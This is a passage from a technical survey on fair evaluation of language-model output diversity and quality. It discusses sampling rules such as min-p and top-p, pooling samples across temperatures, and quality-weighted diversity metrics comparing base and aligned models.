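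To equalise the tuning, Schaeffer and colleagues ran nine models on GSM8K, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They tried 31 temperatures from 0 to 3 and six thresholds for each truncation rule. They drew the same number of settings, from 1 to 100, at random for each rule, recorded the best score, and repeated the draw 150 times. Plain temperature sampling has no threshold to vary, so they couldn't search it as widely.

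The rules performed about equally well when tuned equally. In a blog post also called *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the choice of rule made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better for the other three. After Nguyen and colleagues objected to the prompt format, a second run with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p did better for two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models.

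This sweep measured only accuracy, so it can't refute the claim that min-p gives more variety at the same quality. Nguyen and colleagues support that claim with a comparison of 20 settings for each rule, in which min-p mostly gave a better combination of accuracy and diversity among correct answers. They also defend comparisons at fixed temperatures, arguing that users usually pick one temperature and keep it.

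Nguyen and colleagues' evidence from human readers is weaker. One of their two conditions set top-p to 0.1, which leaves a single token to choose from whenever the most likely token has a probability of at least 0.1. Readers gave the resulting stories 2.4 out of 10 for diversity at $T = 1$, compared with 5.8 for min-p. Nguyen and colleagues included this condition when they tested whether min-p was better overall. Schaeffer and colleagues excluded it and added the scores for plain temperature sampling, which the original paper had left out. After they corrected for the number of tests, min-p was significantly better in one of twelve comparisons.

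Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second study with top-p at 0.9 and 0.95, and they believe it confirms the first. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p led only in conditions where it scored lower than it did at milder settings. A user who wants the best combination of quality and diversity would therefore have no reason to choose those conditions.

The same safeguards apply to comparisons of base and aligned models. The researcher should try the same number of settings on each model, choose each model's best setting on one set of prompts, and measure its performance on another. A badly chosen setting for the base model can enlarge or shrink the apparent effect of alignment, just as top-p 0.1 enlarged the apparent benefit of min-p.

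### Pooling samples across temperatures

A model can use different temperatures for different attempts at the same problem. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* tested this with temperatures from 0 to 1.2, using 1,024 attempts per problem at each non-zero temperature and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B solved 60.0% at $T = 0.6$ and 73.3% when attempts from all temperatures were pooled.

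The pool contained about twelve times as many attempts, so the researchers also tested a larger sample at one temperature. At $T = 0.7$, going from 1,024 attempts to 13,312 produced no additional sound solutions. Some extra answers were correct, but when the researchers checked the reasoning with GPT-5, these turned out to be guesses. Pooling solved two more problems than this larger sample, a gain of 6.7 percentage points. It solved four more than sampling at $T = 0.6$, so half of that gain apparently came from 0.6 being a worse choice than 0.7.

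The proposed explanation is that some hard problems can be solved only at particular temperatures. In one example, the model solved a problem twice in 1,024 attempts at $T = 0.7$ and never at $T = 0.9$. This is weak evidence on its own, because a model with a true success rate of 2 in 1,024 would fail all 1,024 attempts about 14% of the time. The larger sample at $T = 0.7$ is better evidence that varying the temperature matters, but it covers only one model and a gain of two problems.

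The researchers then compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning. They ran Polaris at $T = 1.4$, as its developers recommend. At a single temperature, giving Qwen3-4B more attempts narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When its attempts were pooled over temperatures from 0 to 1.4, Qwen3-4B solved 27 of the 30 problems, the same number as Polaris. Two of the three problems that each model failed were the same.

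Qwen3-4B probably had more attempts per question than Polaris. The paper reports 128 samples per question without specifying whether this is the total or the number at each temperature. The main experiments drew a full set of samples at every non-zero temperature. If this one did too, in the same steps of 0.1, Qwen3-4B had about 1,800 attempts per question and Polaris had 128. If 128 was the total, both models had the same number of attempts, but only Qwen3-4B's were spread across several temperatures. A fair test would give both models the same total and pool each model's samples across temperatures.

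Pooling is also an unusually generous form of tuning, because counting a problem as solved if any temperature solves it amounts to choosing the best temperature for each problem after seeing the results. Users can benefit from this only if they can check the answers, as a programmer with a good set of tests can.

Qwen3-4B is also not a base model in the strict sense. It ran in thinking mode, which comes from post-training, whereas the pretrained model is Qwen3-4B-Base. The result therefore concerns what further reinforcement learning adds to a post-trained model. It gives no direct evidence about whether pooling would let a pretrained model match an aligned one, or let an aligned model recover a base model's variety.

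### Tuning the rival instead

In the AIME test described earlier, Zhang, Lu and colleagues tuned the temperature only for the model trained with reinforcement learning. They ran that model at $T = 0.4$, 0.6 and 0.8, but ran their hybrid of the base and trained models only at 0.6. The trained model did best at 0.6, with a pass@256 of 61.40%, and the hybrid scored 6.1 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). The hybrid's lead is more convincing because the trained model had the advantage of extra tuning. But three temperatures are a narrow search. The trained model's results at 0.6 and 0.8 differ by about three problems, so its best setting could easily lie between or beyond the temperatures tested. The recommended temperature for Polaris, 1.4, is well outside this range.

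The check is less conclusive for the base model. At $T = 0.6$ the base model solved 61.64% of the problems within 256 attempts, almost the same as the trained model. The comparison includes no base model runs at 0.4 or 0.8. Those runs could have raised the base model's best score but not lowered it, so the near tie may understate how well a tuned base model would do.

### Diversity above a quality threshold

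Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, built the quality floor into the diversity score itself. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that describe a function's input but not what it should compute, and sampled 32 programs per task. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and always returns something. Two valid programs count as the same if they return the same outputs on all test inputs. The score, effective semantic diversity, is

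$$\frac{\text{number of different behaviours among valid programs}}{\text{number of programs sampled}}.$$

One study compared base models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained by supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Many of these versions came from Tulu, a series of openly released post-trained models. When diversity was measured by embedding distance, ignoring validity, the preference-tuned models scored 2.3 standard deviations lower than the base models. On effective semantic diversity, which takes validity into account, they scored 1.3 standard deviations higher than the base models. They also scored higher than the models that had only supervised fine-tuning, by a smaller margin.

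A simple example shows how the result can reverse. Suppose a base model writes 8 valid programs out of 32, each with a different behaviour, while the aligned model writes 30 valid programs with 12 different behaviours. The base model scores $8/32 = 0.25$ and the aligned model $12/32 = 0.375$, even though many of the aligned model's valid programs are duplicates and none of the base model's are. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern between fine-tuned and preference-tuned models. The preference-tuned models had more duplicates among their valid programs, but they wrote so many more valid programs that they still scored higher.

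The result is therefore compatible with Karouzos and colleagues' finding that much of the loss remains among correct outputs on most of their checkable tasks. Their measure shows how much two correct outputs differ, but it does not increase when a model produces more of them.

Shypula and colleagues repeated the test with 100 story prompts. They had GPT-4.1 mini judge both the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair. The contribution of a pair is

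$$V_1 \times V_2 \times (1 - \text{similarity}),$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the two quality scores between 0 and 1. Preference-tuned models again led on average, but not in every case. The table gives the results for models built on Llama-3.1-70B when the prompt contained no worked examples. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | Quality | Diversity, ignoring quality | Diversity, weighted by quality |
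|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 56.1 | 59.9 | 18.0 |
| Tulu 3, fine-tuned only | 68.3 | 56.8 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3, with DPO | 90.2 | 24.9 | 17.9 |
| Tulu 3, with reinforcement learning | 92.0 | 21.2 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4 | 29.1 | 11.3 |

Here the fine-tuned model did best, and the base model narrowly beat the best of the three preference-tuned models. Adding two worked examples to the prompt lowered the base model's weighted score to 10.1 and raised that of Tulu 3 with reinforcement learning to 18.6. In the eight-billion-parameter family, without examples, the base model scored 9.9 and Tulu 3 with reinforcement learning scored 19.0.

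Someone who prefers base models can object that the story score weights quality heavily. It multiplies by the quality of both stories, so doubling every quality score would quadruple the total. If we instead multiply average diversity by average quality once, the large base model scores about 34 and its best preference-tuned rival about 22. The two eight-billion-parameter models both score about 22. This calculation is rough because it uses averages, but it shows that the ranking depends on how much quality a user is willing to give up for variety. Shypula and colleagues describe their measure as diversity above a quality threshold, but for stories it penalizes lower quality gradually instead of applying a threshold.

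For programs, an advocate of base models can object that the comparison fixes the budget at 32 samples. A programmer who can discard broken programs automatically can draw more samples, and may care only about how many different working programs result. In the example above, 64 programs from the base model would give 16 different behaviours if duplicates stayed rare, compared with 12 from 32 programs by the aligned model. Doubling the aligned model's sample as well might add few new behaviours. Shypula and colleagues call for tests of whether some kinds of model run out of new programs sooner than others.

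The argument works less well for stories, because no program can discard the bad ones, so someone has to read them. Even for code, running without an error is a low standard. A function that returns zero for every input meets it, so some of the variety in either model's output may be worthless.

In a separate test with three Llama 3.1 models, effective semantic diversity fell when the temperature was too low or too high. Comparing one model near its peak with another far from its peak would therefore be misleading. Shypula and colleagues used validity to score the outputs, not to choose a temperature for each model. A stricter test would try the same number of temperatures for each model, find the one at which each produces the largest number of distinct valid programs, and compare those numbers.

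### Models with a fixed temperature

Some commercial models do not let users change the temperature. GPT-5 mini returned an error for a request at $T = 0.2$ because it supports only the default value of 1, according to the error message that a user posted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept a temperature, a top-p threshold, or a request for token probabilities only when the user turns reasoning off.

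These limits apply to particular models, and a provider can change them with the next release. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and the GPT-5 rules may not apply to them. An evaluator should check the documentation for the exact model and reasoning mode, then send a trial request at a temperature other than 1.

When a model's temperature is fixed, a comparison at the default setting measures the loss that all its users face. But the model then appears as only one point on the graph of quality against diversity.

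An evaluator can still compare a closed model at a fixed temperature with an open base model run at many temperatures. If the closed model's point lies above the base model's curve, it gives better outputs at that level of variety. If it lies below, the base model does better there, but the closed model might reach a better point at a temperature its provider doesn't offer. Companies rarely release the base model behind a closed product, so the evaluator usually has to use a different one. Any gap then reflects differences in size and pretraining as well as alignment.

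Without token probabilities, the evaluator can't match token entropy either, but can still adjust the base model's temperature until its outputs are as varied as the aligned model's, then compare quality. Turning reasoning off would restore control of the temperature for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, but the results of a temperature sweep would then apply to the model without reasoning. Removing the reasoning can itself change the variety and quality of the answers, as the summaries from the Olmo 3 Think models showed.
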